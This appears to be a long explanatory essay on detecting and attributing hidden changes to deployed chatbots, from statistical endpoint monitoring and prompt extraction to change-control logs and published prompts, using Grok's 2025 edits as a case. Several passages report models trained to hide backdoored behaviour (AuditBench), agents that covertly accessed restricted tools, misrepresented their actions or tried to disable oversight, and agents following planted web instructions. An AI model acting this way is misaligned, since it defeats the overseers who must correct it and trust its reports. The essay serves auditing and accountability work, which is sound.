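Suppose a model gives "Yes" and "Sure" equal scores as the first word of its answer. To turn scores into probabilities, the software first divides them by a setting called temperature, which developers can often choose. If an engineer's edit happens to raise the score for "Yes" by 0.05, the split at temperature 1 shifts from 50–50 to about 51–49, and a tester would need thousands of answers to notice. At temperature 0.01, the same edit produces an effective gap of 5, so the model answers "Yes" more than 99% of the time and a tester could see the change in a handful of answers.

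This doesn't work if one word has a clear lead. If "Yes" starts 2 points ahead, the model outputs "Yes" every time at low temperature, before and after the edit. Chauvin and colleagues prove more generally that, as the temperature approaches zero, the signal-to-noise ratio falls to zero when one word leads, but grows without limit when words are tied, for almost any small change to the model.

Exact ties should be rare in theory, but they are common in practice because computers round the scores and other traffic on a server makes them fluctuate slightly. To find ties, the researchers sent very short random questions three times each at the lowest temperature and kept those that produced more than one answer. They then asked each of these 50 times to record how often each word appeared. Later checks repeated each question only three times. If two words used to alternate and now only one appears,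 the model has probably changed.

The researchers looked for near-ties on 131 endpoints, covering 78 models from 34 providers, and found at least one on 102 of them (78%). They left out free services and expensive models, so the figure may not hold for the most advanced chatbots. Their search also failed on two endpoints that hid the reasoning they did before answering, which may be a growing problem as more chatbots work that way.

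The table compares costs and accuracy, with costs based on the prices OpenAI charged for GPT-4.1. AUC, a common measure of accuracy, is the chance that a test rates a changed model as more suspicious than an unchanged one. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect test would score 1. The log-probability figures come from an earlier trial on five models, and the others come from a trial on nine.

| Method | What the tester must be able to see | Cost of hourly checks for a year | AUC |
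|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | Probabilities for the next word | $0.14 | 0.92 |
| B3IT | Words only | $2.20 | 0.90 |
| Closest rival that sees words only | Words only | $67 | 0.88 |

When the researchers limited that rival to B3IT's budget, its score fell to 0.61.

A tester can't read the false alarm rate from an AUC, but can estimate it with simple arithmetic. A fair coin tossed three times lands the same way up a quarter of the time. So if a tester asks one near-tied question three times and raises the alarm whenever one of the two words is missing, an unchanged model will trigger a false alarm about 25% of the time. Asking ten times cuts this to about 0.2%. If one of the words has really dropped out, the tester is very unlikely to miss it, because that would happen only if all 50 of the original answers were the surviving word. In practice the researchers averaged over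 five questions, and on live services they counted a change only if it lasted at least four days.

They used a separate, earlier list for that live monitoring. They checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. The provider Together AI had announced one of these in its public changelog: from 29 January, requests for an older Mistral model would go to an entirely different model. Two more may reflect a similar swap.

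Near-ties on one model are hardly more likely than chance to be near-ties on another, so a tester has to find new ones for each model. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) instead proposes using one fixed set of questions everywhere. Its method adds up evidence over time, using a statistic that lets the tester keep checking the results and stop whenever they are convincing.

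### The alarm is the same whatever the cause

B3IT works "regardless of the change's origin or intensity". That suits a developer who only wants to know whether a product is stable, but it means an alarm doesn't help explain a change. At the invented company whose chatbot answers questions about fluoride, the same alarm could go off because an engineer secretly added a line to the prompt, because the head of product approved one, or because a compiler had started dropping the most likely word.

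A test of a model's outputs can also detect a trivial change. In their log-probability study, Chauvin and colleagues checked 189 endpoints every hour for over four months and found 37 suspected changes. In one case, the probabilities stayed the same and only the text attached to them changed, probably because somebody made a superficial edit to the software that converts words into numbers and back.

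Another of the 37 suspected changes was to xAI's Grok 4, between July and October 2025. The data don't show what it was. The researchers had asked some providers about earlier suspected changes. Lambda and Nebius AI replied that they couldn't share details, and xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected models whose weights anyone can download, which are the ones users might expect to stay the same.

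An alarm does supply a date. If a company says that an unapproved edit went live on 14 May but an outsider's records show the answers shifting on 9 May, the company needs to explain the discrepancy. Nobody has reported such a check on xAI's account, and these methods might not have detected the edit. They test the interfaces that companies offer to software developers, and xAI said that the edit affected the prompt of the bot on X. A developer monitoring Grok through its programming interface might have seen no change while the bot on X was telling baseball fans about South Africa.

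Light monitoring can also miss faults that affect few people. Anthropic's routing error of August 2025 at first sent 0.8% of requests for one model to the wrong servers. A tester who collected 15 answers a day, as in the B3IT trial, would have had about an 11% chance each day of getting at least one answer from a wrong server. The tester would probably have dismissed such an answer as noise.

A provider that doesn't want its models monitored could recognise the test questions and answer them from a stored copy of the old model, though it would risk a worse scandal if anyone found out. It could also make testing more expensive. On 24 September 2025, between 16:00 and 17:00 UTC, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output (a token is a word or part of one) from its GPT-4.1 models when customers used them through OpenRouter. This ended one-word tests through OpenRouter, although OpenAI's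 own interface still allowed them. OpenAI may well have had a reason unrelated to testing.

### Comparing a model with a trusted copy

All these methods compare a model's current behavior with its past behavior, so they can't help someone who starts watching after the change. A tester with a trusted copy of the model can compare it directly with the current one at any time.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compares a provider's answers with those of a trusted copy of the model. The tester sends the provider an ordinary question once, has the copy answer it many times, and ranks the provider's answer among the copy's by how predictable its wording is to the copy. If the provider is running the same model, its answer is equally likely to land at any rank, so over many questions the ranks should spread out evenly. If they bunch together,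 the provider is probably running something else. The test was tried on compressed models, retrained models, models with a hidden prompt that weakened their safety rules, and complete substitutes, and it beat two older tests in every case. Because the questions look like normal traffic, a provider would struggle to pick them out and use the correct model only for those.

Even honest providers don't all run a model in the same way. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), Cai, Shi and colleagues put 100 questions to several services with the randomness turned off. The answers never exactly matched those from the researchers' own copies of the models, probably because of differences in hardware and software. The researchers also trained classifiers to tell compressed models from the originals by their writing, but the classifiers did no better than chance.

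TokenRhythm Technologies' *API-TAIL* (2026) tries to allow for these honest differences. It first adjusts for any shift that affects a whole batch of answers, such as a provider's choice of temperature, and then counts the individual answers that still look wrong for the advertised model. On 26 endpoints that appeared to be honest, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. When a cheaper model secretly wrote a tenth of the answers to 200 questions, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 trials. It never detected the substitution in one of the other three, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served from the developer's own platform.

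That design suits customers who worry that they are paying for a better model than they get. It is poorly suited to investigating Grok's prompt, because *API-TAIL* treats a provider's default system prompt as a legitimate difference and tries to disregard its effect. A test of this kind also needs the model's weights, which the companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and the current Grok do not publish.

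### Getting the instructions out of the model

Once people know a chatbot has changed, statistics can help narrow down how. In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) had models write thousands of fictional reviews and news items, and compared features such as emotional tone and range of vocabulary. They were partly interested in prompt edits that shift the overall tone of a chatbot's answers while each answer still looks normal. A test like theirs might show that the fluoride chatbot's answers had become gloomier since Friday, but it wouldn't show whether the cause was a new prompt or a new model.

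Asking a chatbot for its instructions can work, because the system prompt is part of the text the model is processing, and the model can copy it out. The model has no such access to its training. When Cai and colleagues asked models for technical details about themselves, such as their size, the models answered correctly less than 5% of the time. They often refused or made up a figure.

A company can also change a model's description of itself. Cai and colleagues gave models made by Google, Mistral and Alibaba a one-line prompt that identified them as Llama, made by Meta. The models' outputs then named their real makers much less often, although an output occasionally contradicted the prompt and stated that the model was trained by Mistral AI, "not Meta AI".

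In May 2025 Grok gave several different explanations for its remarks about South Africa. On Wednesday 14 May it responded that it "appears I was instructed to address the topic", according to *Musk's Grok AI chatbot says it 'appears that I was instructed'*, a CNBC report carried by NBC DFW. By Thursday morning it answered that it "wasn't programmed" to promote harmful ideologies. It also attributed the remarks to its creators at xAI and, later, to a rogue employee. But xAI confirmed that somebody had added an instruction on a political topic, so Grok was right on the main point.

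Grok's outputs are weaker evidence of how that instruction was worded. Landymore, in *Smoking Gun?*, quotes a post in which Grok claimed to be "instructed to accept white genocide as real". That fits poorly with the many replies in which it called the claim disputed, although the instruction may have conflicted with the rest of its prompt and training. Zeynep Tufekci got Grok to produce what looked like the full text, but she warned in a New York Times essay, quoted by the blog Simanaitis Says (2025), that it was "just as possible that there was no system prompt at all", or at least not that one, and that Grok had made up a plausible story. Fast Company (2025) also found it hard to tell whether Grok's claim reflected its prompt, its later training or a hallucination.

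Grok could also search X, where users were already guessing that xAI had tampered with it. A similar claim from Grok could still be correct, but it is weaker evidence than one made without access to those guesses.

Some checks can make an extracted prompt more believable:

- Several people can ask in separate new conversations and compare the results. CNBC reproduced Grok's statements from more than one account. A short claim that recurs is weak evidence, because one model may keep inventing the same story, but several hundred words that match exactly are hard to explain unless the model is copying them.
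- Somebody can put the extracted text in front of the same model, through its programming interface, and see whether the strange behaviour returns. If it does, the text is at least sufficient to cause it.
- People can look for other behaviour that the text would predict.
- The company can confirm the text, as Babuschkin did in February 2025. This settles the matter, but it depends on the company's cooperation.

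The third check is less decisive than it sounds. A few days after the South Africa replies, Grok was questioning the accepted history of the Holocaust. The Decoder (2025) suggested that this might have been a side effect of the edit, because the text that Tufekci obtained reportedly included an instruction to be sceptical of "mainstream narratives" generally. If so, the Holocaust answers support her text being genuine. But the prompt that xAI published on 15 May, without the edit, also included an instruction to be wary of mainstream authority. That instruction could have had the same effect, so the answers are poor evidence that her text was genuine.

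All of this concerns models that were not trained to hide anything. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 test models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. At first, many of the models readily described their behaviour when asked. The researchers then trained them on examples of successful interrogations, rewritten so that the model revealed nothing, and the models admitted their behaviour much less often.

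The researchers also tried adjusting the models' internal calculations to make them more honest, but the adjusted models often confessed to faults they didn't have. An AI investigator wasted time on these false leads and identified the real behaviour in 22% of attempts, compared with 36% when it simply chatted to the unadjusted models. So neither a denial nor a confession from a chatbot proves whether the company did anything wrong.

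### Auditors who can look inside

If questioning a model is so unreliable, inspecting its weights and training data seems much better. The best-known evidence is a 2025 experiment by Samuel Marks and colleagues, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. They trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, trained it further to conceal this, and challenged four teams to find out what was wrong with it. As Sheshadri and colleagues recount, the three teams that had the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which had only its outputs, failed.

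The result is suggestive, but only one team lost, so nobody can separate the effect of access from that of skill or luck. *AuditBench* was an attempt to repeat the exercise on a larger scale. Its investigator, a small AI model called Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each test model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses each time.

| Tools | Share of attempts that found the hidden behaviour |
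|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 36% |
| The best black-box tool, in which a second AI writes many varied openings for the model to continue | 58% |
| All tools, averaged over the easiest group of models | 51% |
| All tools, averaged over the hardest group of models | 22% |

The tools for examining a model's internal workings helped with the easiest models, but the best black-box tools helped more. On the hardest models, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than about two percentage points.

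Differences between the two experiments may explain why this result seems to contradict the 2025 game. None of the *AuditBench* tools gave the investigator the training data, which the three winning teams had. The investigator also used its tools poorly. In two-thirds of the runs in which it could have had the model continue a piece of raw text, it never tried. A skilled human team might learn much more from the same access. It is fair to conclude that weights are less useful than they sound if nobody knows how to read them, and that training data may be more useful.

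The black-box results also overstate what the public can do. Some of the best tools let the investigator write the start of the model's reply or have the model write the user's next message, which chat apps don't normally allow. One test model gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic, and treated everybody else normally. The investigator rarely discovered this by chatting, but when it had the model write the user's side of the conversation, the model kept inventing users from Anthropic. The investigator then found the favouritism in 14 or 15 runs out of 16 on two versions of the model. An ordinary customer would have had no way to do this, and no reason to suspect anything unless they worked at Anthropic.

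Auditors who see only a model's outputs may miss a hidden loyalty even with a strong hint. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, auditors did only modestly better once they knew whom the loyalty served.

### Who meant it

Suppose users notice that the fluoride chatbot has started calling water treatment a government plot. They extract a line in its prompt instructing it to do so, and the company confirms that the line was there. The investigator now knows what changed but still has to determine whether the change was rogue, sanctioned or accidental.

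Bayes' rule is a way to work out how much a piece of evidence should change an investigator's mind. The investigator starts with a probability for each explanation, multiplies it by how likely the evidence would be if that explanation were true, and rescales the results to add up to 1. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the method and are not estimates for xAI or any other company.

Before seeing any evidence, the investigator estimates a 20% chance that the change was rogue, 30% that it was sanctioned and 50% that it was an accident. A political line in the prompt is quite likely if somebody wanted the chatbot to behave this way, with or without permission, so the investigator puts its likelihood at 0.6 in both cases. Sentences about government plots rarely get into a prompt by accident, so the likelihood in that case is only 0.02.

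| | Rogue | Sanctioned | Accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Likelihood of finding the line | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.02 |
| The two multiplied | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| Probability after finding the line | 39% | 58% | 3% |

The line almost rules out an accident. But the odds of a rogue edit against a sanctioned one are still 2 to 3, as they were at the start, because the line was equally likely under both. Another thousand screenshots of the same behaviour would not change those odds.

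The investigator can nearly rule out an accident because of the 0.02 likelihood, which may be too low for a company that leaves old instructions in its code. xAI said that an update revived some in July 2025. If the investigator raises the likelihood to 0.2, the probability of an accident rises to 25%. The result also depends on the prior probability. With the likelihood still at 0.02, an engineer who was 90% sure of an accident before seeing the line, and divided the other 10% in the same proportions, would give it 23% afterward.

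Outputs can occasionally help distinguish a rogue edit from a sanctioned one. For example, a botched edit is a little more likely to have skipped review. If the investigator thinks a rogue employee is twice as likely as an approved change to produce such errors, the odds that the edit was rogue rise from 2:3 to 4:3. That shift is real but too small to justify firing anyone. Strong evidence would be an output that one of the two kinds of edit would hardly ever produce, such as a line insulting the chief executive, which management is unlikely to have approved.

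Evidence from inside the company can distinguish the three explanations far better than the model's outputs can. Suppose the investigator sees the approval records and finds none for this line. The likelihood of finding no record is 0.9 for a rogue edit, 0.1 for a sanctioned edit and 0.3 for an accident, since some accidents begin with an approved update and others with a slip that nobody approved. Multiplying again gives 84% for rogue, 14% for sanctioned and 2% for an accident.

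Suppose the person suspected of approving the line also controls the records. A manager in that position could have given the order aloud or deleted the entry afterwards, so a missing record would no longer be surprising if the change was sanctioned. The investigator raises the likelihood of a missing record under a sanctioned change from 0.1 to 0.6 and keeps the other two likelihoods the same. The rogue and sanctioned explanations then have a probability of about 49% each. To return the rogue explanation to 84%, the investigator would need a copy of the records that the manager could not have altered.

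## What internal records can show, and who gets to see them

A tamper-proof copy of the records is useful only if the records were good to begin with. Companies produce them through change control, the rules and tools that govern who may alter a live product, who must review each change and what the system stores about it. Well-run change control can usually show what changed and which account changed it. It is less reliable at showing who approved the change, because a manager's spoken order may not be recorded.

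### From a proposed line to a live one

Suppose an engineer at the fluoride company wants the chatbot to put the national health agency's advice first. With ordinary change control, the edit goes through six steps:

1. The engineer edits a copy of the prompt and submits it with a short reason. Version-control software, which keeps every successive version of a file, stores the old wording, the new wording, the engineer's account name and the time.
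2. A colleague reads the difference between the two versions, tries the new prompt on some test questions and comments on it.
3. Someone with the authority to approve prompt edits does so. At a small company this may be the same colleague. The approval should apply only to the exact text, so that adding one more word cancels it.
4. A release program copies the approved prompt to the live servers, perhaps for 1% of users at first. The engineer has no way of doing this by hand.
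5. The program automatically records which version went live, when, and on whose approval.
6. If the answers get worse, someone on duty restores the previous version, which engineers call a rollback. The program records that too.

| Record | What changed? | Who changed it? | Did anyone approve it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | The exact wording the engineer wanted | The account that submitted it | No evidence |
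| Review comments | Sometimes the effect the reviewer expected | The reviewer's account, not the author's | Only that somebody read it |
| Approval | The version that somebody accepted | The approver's account | Yes, if the approver had the authority |
| Release entry | The version users actually got, and when | The account or program that released it | Only if it matches an approval |
| Rollback entry | When the old wording returned | The account that restored it | Nothing about the original edit |

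An investigator still has to check an approval against the rules in force at the time. xAI has not made public the rules that applied to Grok's February edit.

These records cover only the prompt file. If a code update adds old instructions to the conversation by another route, as xAI said happened in July 2025, the history of the prompt file will show no edit. To catch this, a company has to store the text its servers send to the model and compare it with the last approved version.

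### Where the chain breaks

Many gaps in such records have ordinary causes. If six engineers share a login called "prompt-admin", the log can show that one of them made a change, but not which one. The investigator then needs other evidence, such as which laptop connected or who was in the building.

Emergency access, which lets a few people skip review, is another gap. At a careful company, using it alerts several colleagues, and whoever used it has to justify the edit the next morning. Without the alert, people could use emergency access to avoid review unnoticed. xAI has never explained how someone "circumvented" review in May 2025, but if the person used emergency access, a decent log would show it.

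Spoken approval is a harder problem because logs don't record it. If the head of product tells an engineer in a corridor to go ahead, the engineer will look rogue to anyone who reads the log. If an executive asks aloud for a line, and an engineer submits it and a colleague approves it, the log will contain an ordinary edit with no trace of the executive. So even if xAI published complete and genuine logs for both of the edits it disowned, they might not show whether anyone had asked for the edits.

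Whoever runs the logging system may be able to edit the log. One defence is to chain the entries together. The system computes a short code from each entry and includes it in the next one, so changing an old entry makes every later code wrong. An administrator who deleted entry 312 could hide this by recomputing all the codes that follow. But if an outside auditor had already received a copy of the code for entry 400, the recomputed chain would no longer match it.

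Chaining log entries can't reveal a change that nobody recorded, and it doesn't make the entries true. Even the dates need independent evidence. In April 2026 Willison had an AI tool turn Anthropic's published prompts into a version-control history with "fake git commit dates", so that readers could browse the changes in order. Willison did this openly, but a company could set false commit dates in the same way to make an edit look older than it was.

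### Two approvals for a model

Changing the weights involves larger files and more people, but the same principles apply. Banerjee and Aarne want more than one person to approve each release and someone independent to verify that the servers are running the approved model. A company can enforce this with digital signatures. Each approver uses a secret key to produce a code for the exact model file, and the servers load only models with two valid codes.

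Banerjee and Aarne also propose that the log include what testing took place and how the approvers intended the model to behave. Recording the intended behavior takes little effort and is unusually useful, because it is direct evidence of what the approvers wanted before anything went wrong. If the entry for a new version of the fluoride chatbot reads "shorter answers, no change to medical advice" and the chatbot then stops mentioning safe doses, the investigator has good reason to think that nobody wanted that result. A dishonest approver could write a misleading entry, but would have to do so in advance and under their own name.

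Signatures protect a finished model much better than one in training. The weights change at every step, so there is no fixed file to compare them with. A company could save a snapshot of every step, but a model with a trillion weights takes up two terabytes at two bytes per weight. Saving it 100,000 times would require 200 petabytes, not counting the training data and settings that an auditor would also want. Auditors also can't check the weights by repeating the training, because two runs of the same process don't normally produce identical weights.

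Signing the weights also doesn't protect against a change to the prompt. Banerjee and Aarne point out that an attacker who has planted a hidden behaviour in a model could put the phrase that triggers it in the system prompt. The model file would still match its signatures, and a reviewer who saw the phrase might think it harmless.

Companies describe these controls only in general terms. Anthropic said in May 2025 that its security measures included two-person authorisation for access to model weights. The rule is aimed mainly at theft, but it also makes it harder for a lone employee to tamper with the files. Outsiders can't tell from such a statement whether two people examined a given release.

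Banerjee and Aarne suggest that a company test its training data filters by planting bad samples and seeing whether the filters catch them. An auditor could test prompt review in a similar way, by having an ordinary engineer try to push a harmless, unapproved edit live.

### A suspect at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, staff at OpenAI's San Francisco offices found a small circuit board with a microphone, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. Nine days later the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer who had worked at the company since July 2025. He has pleaded not guilty. The case concerns alleged eavesdropping, not any change to ChatGPT or another product, but it shows how an AI company can trace a suspicious object to a named suspect and what evidence that takes.

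OpenAI worked out that somebody had installed the device on about 28 September, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). The room had no camera at the time, but cameras elsewhere in the building had recorded Alfozan near it on ten days that month. He was not authorised to use the room. *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot* (Gioino, 2026) reports that he was there from 2:18 p.m. to 6:30 p.m. on 28 September. The company then put a camera in the room. It filmed him entering and checking behind the television, according to the FBI account in *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* (Tucker, 2026). This happened on 5 October, the same day security staff opened a bag he had left in a printer room and found his wallet, his ID and a second recording board.

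Investigators also used account records. According to an FBI affidavit, someone using an account linked to Alfozan's wife asked a chatbot between 24 and 30 September for help building an audio recorder with an encrypted memory card. The complaint does not charge her. Investigators connected the requests to Alfozan because the chats referred to his own account and the two accounts shared identifiers and internet addresses. About six weeks earlier, the affidavit alleges, he had asked one of OpenAI's internal AI tools which meeting rooms held six or more people and where external partners usually met.

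OpenAI dismissed Alfozan and referred the matter to the FBI. According to ABC News' *OpenAI employee accused of planting a bug* (2026), the company said it had used its own models to trace the device to an employee and had "no indications" that he had improperly accessed weights, source code or customer data. He faces one charge of intercepting, or trying to intercept, spoken communications, which carries up to five years in prison. It is unclear whether the device recorded anyone, because OpenAI could not recover or decrypt any files from a copy of the device's memory card.

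No single record would have been enough. The chatbot account pointed to the wrong person, and footage of an employee in a corridor proves little. Combined with the film from inside the room, they make a much stronger case, though no jury has heard it yet. Someone investigating a prompt edit could also combine evidence, for instance by checking whether the account's owner was at their desk when the edit went live. The hardest question about such an edit is whether a manager approved it. The OpenAI inquiry never had to answer that question, because nobody has suggested that a manager approved the microphone.

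The purpose of the device is still disputed. In October, senior officials presented the arrest as a national security matter. Prosecutors said Alfozan was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, who had tried to recruit him to an AI venture, and that he was days from leaving for Saudi Arabia. His lawyers replied that he had bought the tickets more than two weeks before the alleged bugging, for a stay during his paternity leave, as ABC News' *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room* (2026) reports.

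On 24 November Judge Alex Tse ordered the engineer's release on a $1 million bond. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," Tse said, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026) notes that the complaint does not allege spying. The defence said prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence of trade-secret theft, but prosecutors objected that they were still investigating. The trial is due to start in January, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获准100万美元保释，将戴电子脚镣居家候审* (2026). OpenAI had a suspect within days, but nearly two months later the government still could not show why he wanted the recordings.

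### When an agent makes the edit

The link between an account and a person is also weakening because software agents now write most of the code at some AI companies. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, reported that AI wrote all the code he contributed in December 2025, as Banerjee and Aarne note. An agent often works through the account of whoever started it, so the person named in a log may not have chosen the change.

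Suppose an engineer at the fluoride company asks an agent to shorten the chatbot's prompt. The agent deletes some repetition and a sentence about safe doses for children, then submits the edit under the engineer's name. A second agent reviews it and finds no errors. The engineer, who has 40 such edits to review, approves it without noticing the missing sentence. No person intended the effect, so the change is accidental, but the log would look the same if the engineer had removed the sentence on purpose.

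Other explanations would leave the same entry. The engineer may have told the agent to delete the sentence, or the agent may have followed instructions that a stranger planted on a web page. To tell these apart, an investigator needs to see what the engineer asked for, what the agent read and what it did. Companies can keep this record by giving each agent its own account, linked to the person who started it, and storing the whole session. They can also refuse to count an agent's review as the required review by a second person.

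An investigator may learn more from these records than from an edit made by hand, because an engineer who directs an agent has to put the request into words. An engineer who types the new line leaves a brief reason at best. Part of the case against Alfozan is based on such written requests.

The agent's own account of its work is less dependable. Pistillo and colleagues cite experiments in which models covertly tried to access restricted tools, misrepresented their actions or tried to disable the systems overseeing them. They caution that models may not behave this way in ordinary use. Still, it is sensible to keep session records where the agent can't alter them, just as a manager under suspicion shouldn't control the approval log. Pistillo and colleagues add that most US government rules on insider risk define an insider as a person, so programmes built on those rules may not monitor agents.

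### xAI's public prompts

Outsiders normally see none of these records. The main exception for Grok is the public repository of system prompts that xAI opened in May 2025, after the South Africa replies. In February that year Babuschkin had written that users "should be able to see what it is we're asking Grok to do", and the repository was the company's most concrete attempt to let them. Anthropic had been publishing the prompts for its Claude apps since August 2024, although Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* described xAI as the first leading AI company to publish such prompts.

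At its best, the repository worked as promised, and the public could check what xAI said it had changed against what it had actually changed. In July 2025 xAI explained that Grok 4, asked for its surname, had searched the web and found a meme calling it "MechaHitler". The same day, readers could see the line xAI had added to stop this, an instruction not to trust outside sources about Grok's own identity. They could also see that xAI later lengthened the line.

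The same month, the repository failed to show the change that mattered most. When xAI named the instructions it blamed for Grok's praise of Hitler, Willison found that the one about not being afraid to offend people had never appeared in the published history. xAI may have retired the line before the repository opened in May 2025, which would be an innocent reason for leaving it out. But an update then put the line back into the live product for 16 hours, and the public copy didn't change. Willison urged xAI to have the repository update automatically whenever a new prompt went live, because the manual process was "clearly not adequate".

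The repository was also incomplete in other ways. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* found that Grok's website was accidentally revealing instructions for characters such as a therapist, a romantic companion and a conspiracy theorist meant to persuade users that a secret cabal ran the world. *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), a comparison of AI companies by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, lists the repository's contents. The list includes none of these instructions, only the prompts for Grok 4, Grok 3, the bot on X and a feature that explains posts, plus the text xAI adds when developers connect to Grok directly.

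That comparison dates from November 2025 and describes xAI as releasing its prompts regularly, but the updates then stopped. In late September 2026, xAI's list of its repositories gave 18 November 2025 as the date of the last change to the prompts. The company, which now calls itself SpaceXAI, had updated other public code as recently as 10 September and had released a new flagship model, Grok 4.6, in August (SiliconANGLE, *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities*, 2026). The published prompts are probably out of date, since it is hard to believe that the company ran every later version of Grok on unchanged prompts. Anyone investigating a strange answer from Grok 4.6 could not rely on them.

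xAI's other two promises from May 2025 are harder to check. It has still not explained how the extra check on prompt edits works. The monitoring team had an early test in July, when xAI took hours to stop the Hitler posts. PolitiFact asked xAI that week what it was doing about hate speech and got no answer, according to Czopek.

The repository covers only prompts, and Grok Build, the company's programming tool, shows how much can depend on the rest. In July 2026 researchers discovered that the tool was uploading users' entire code collections to the company's cloud storage. In one test it sent more than five gigabytes when it needed only 192 kilobytes. Musk promised to delete the data, and the company published the tool's 844,530 lines of source code. According to 虎嗅网's *SpaceX开源Grok Build，此前因上传完整代码仓库引发隐私争议* (2026), the upload code was still there, but disabled. A setting on the company's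 servers had stopped the uploads, and the company could in theory reverse it without users installing anything. Outsiders therefore could not verify from the published code that the uploads would stay off or that the old data was gone.

### What reporters learned from old prompts

Old prompts can be valuable even when the collection is incomplete. In 2025, The New York Times used xAI's old prompts to test Grok's politics, an experiment that outsiders can rarely attempt. Reporters connected to Grok through its API, gave the model each prompt in turn, and asked it 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. Because they used the same model throughout, they could trace consistent differences in its answers back to the prompts.

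Some of the shifts were large. With the prompt of 16 May, Grok declined to choose a side on violence without neutral statistics, but in July it associated the left with more violence. The Decoder reports that on 8 July Grok said there were "potentially infinite" genders, and three days later it called that idea "subjective fluff" and said there were two.

The answers changed in different directions. By 11 July about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to the passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). Someone who saw only those answers might have thought a left-leaning employee had tampered with Grok. The direction of a change is therefore a poor guide to what its author intended, even when the prompt is known.

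The reporters also had evidence of what the owner wanted. When Grok named misinformation and disinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, Musk objected and said he would "fix that by morning". Grok's new answer was low fertility rates, a favourite concern of his, as WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025) recounts. A public promise from the owner, followed by the change he promised, is much better evidence of a sanctioned change than the answer alone. No such promise preceded the February or May edits.

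The experiment could cover only the prompts xAI had published, not the unpublished lines blamed for the Hitler posts. The model available to developers may also have differed from the one behind the bot on X. The reporters also tried a business version of Grok that ran without the public bot's editorial instructions, and its answers were much more neutral. The Decoder took this as proof that the slant came from deliberate editorial choices. The comparison is strong evidence that the slant came from the prompts, which xAI had published as its own. But the repository could not show who at xAI had proposed each line, or whether anyone had argued against it.

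### What other companies publish

xAI still published more than most of its rivals. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute found no transparency about the system prompts of leading models from six of the eight companies it examined.

| Company | What it has published | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Prompts for the Claude apps, going back to July 2024 | Descriptions of the tools Claude can use |
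| xAI | Prompts for Grok's chat assistant and its bot on X, with dated edits | Some live instructions in 2025, and any changes between 18 November 2025 and late September 2026 |
| OpenAI | Instructions for Codex, its programming tool | The prompt for ChatGPT |
| Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba | None for their leading models as of November 2025 | Everything |

By April 2026 Willison was calling Anthropic the only major AI company that published the prompts for its chat products. xAI had also published its prompts, but by then its repository had not changed for five months.

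Anthropic's archive is the better record of how a prompt has developed, since it covers more than two years and the company keeps adding to it. It is less helpful for investigating a sudden change, because Anthropic decides when to add a version and readers cannot independently confirm that the published text was live on a particular day.

OpenAI's customers may not even know that a hidden prompt exists. In August 2025 Willison found that GPT-5 could give the date when he connected to it as a developer, although he had not supplied it. OpenAI was evidently adding hidden text. Another user extracted what looked like the full prompt, which included a setting for how long answers should be. Willison thought it was probably accurate but could not confirm it. He said he would be much more comfortable with a hidden prompt if he knew exactly what was in it.

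Publishing instructions doesn't always explain much, either. The public Codex instructions for GPT-5.5 include an order not to mention goblins, gremlins, raccoons or pigeons unless they are clearly relevant. The line doesn't show who asked for it or what had gone wrong.

### Who should see the rest

One argument for companies publishing more is that users have been good at catching bad prompts. They found Grok's February edit within days, without having to rely on an official. There is also little reason to keep a prompt's wording secret, since users often extract it. Renée DiResta has called for companies to disclose manual adjustments, which would go further than publishing prompts.

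Publishing raw logs would expose staff to harassment and show potential intruders which accounts can skip review. A company could black out the names, but readers would then have to trust that it had not blacked out anything else.

An independent investigator could read the originals and publish a summary. Investigators can also ask the engineer and the approver, separately, whether anybody told them to make the edit. Readers of a published log can't do this, and it is probably the only way to uncover a spoken order. The weakness, as with the fluoride company's chief executive, is that management may choose the investigator. It can then also decide which records to hand over and whether to publish the findings.

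A regulator can demand records that a company would rather not share, and can hold them in confidence. Delaney and colleagues prefer this route for details of who has access to what, and the European Union's code of practice already asks signatories to include system prompts in a report on each model. But the public then has to trust the regulator instead of the company, and officials can also overstate a case. In October 2026 the director of the FBI said that Alfozan had hidden the device to capture communications about "super intelligence technology". The public learned how little evidence there was of spying only because a judge examined it in open court. In a confidential inquiry, the director's claim might have gone unchallenged.

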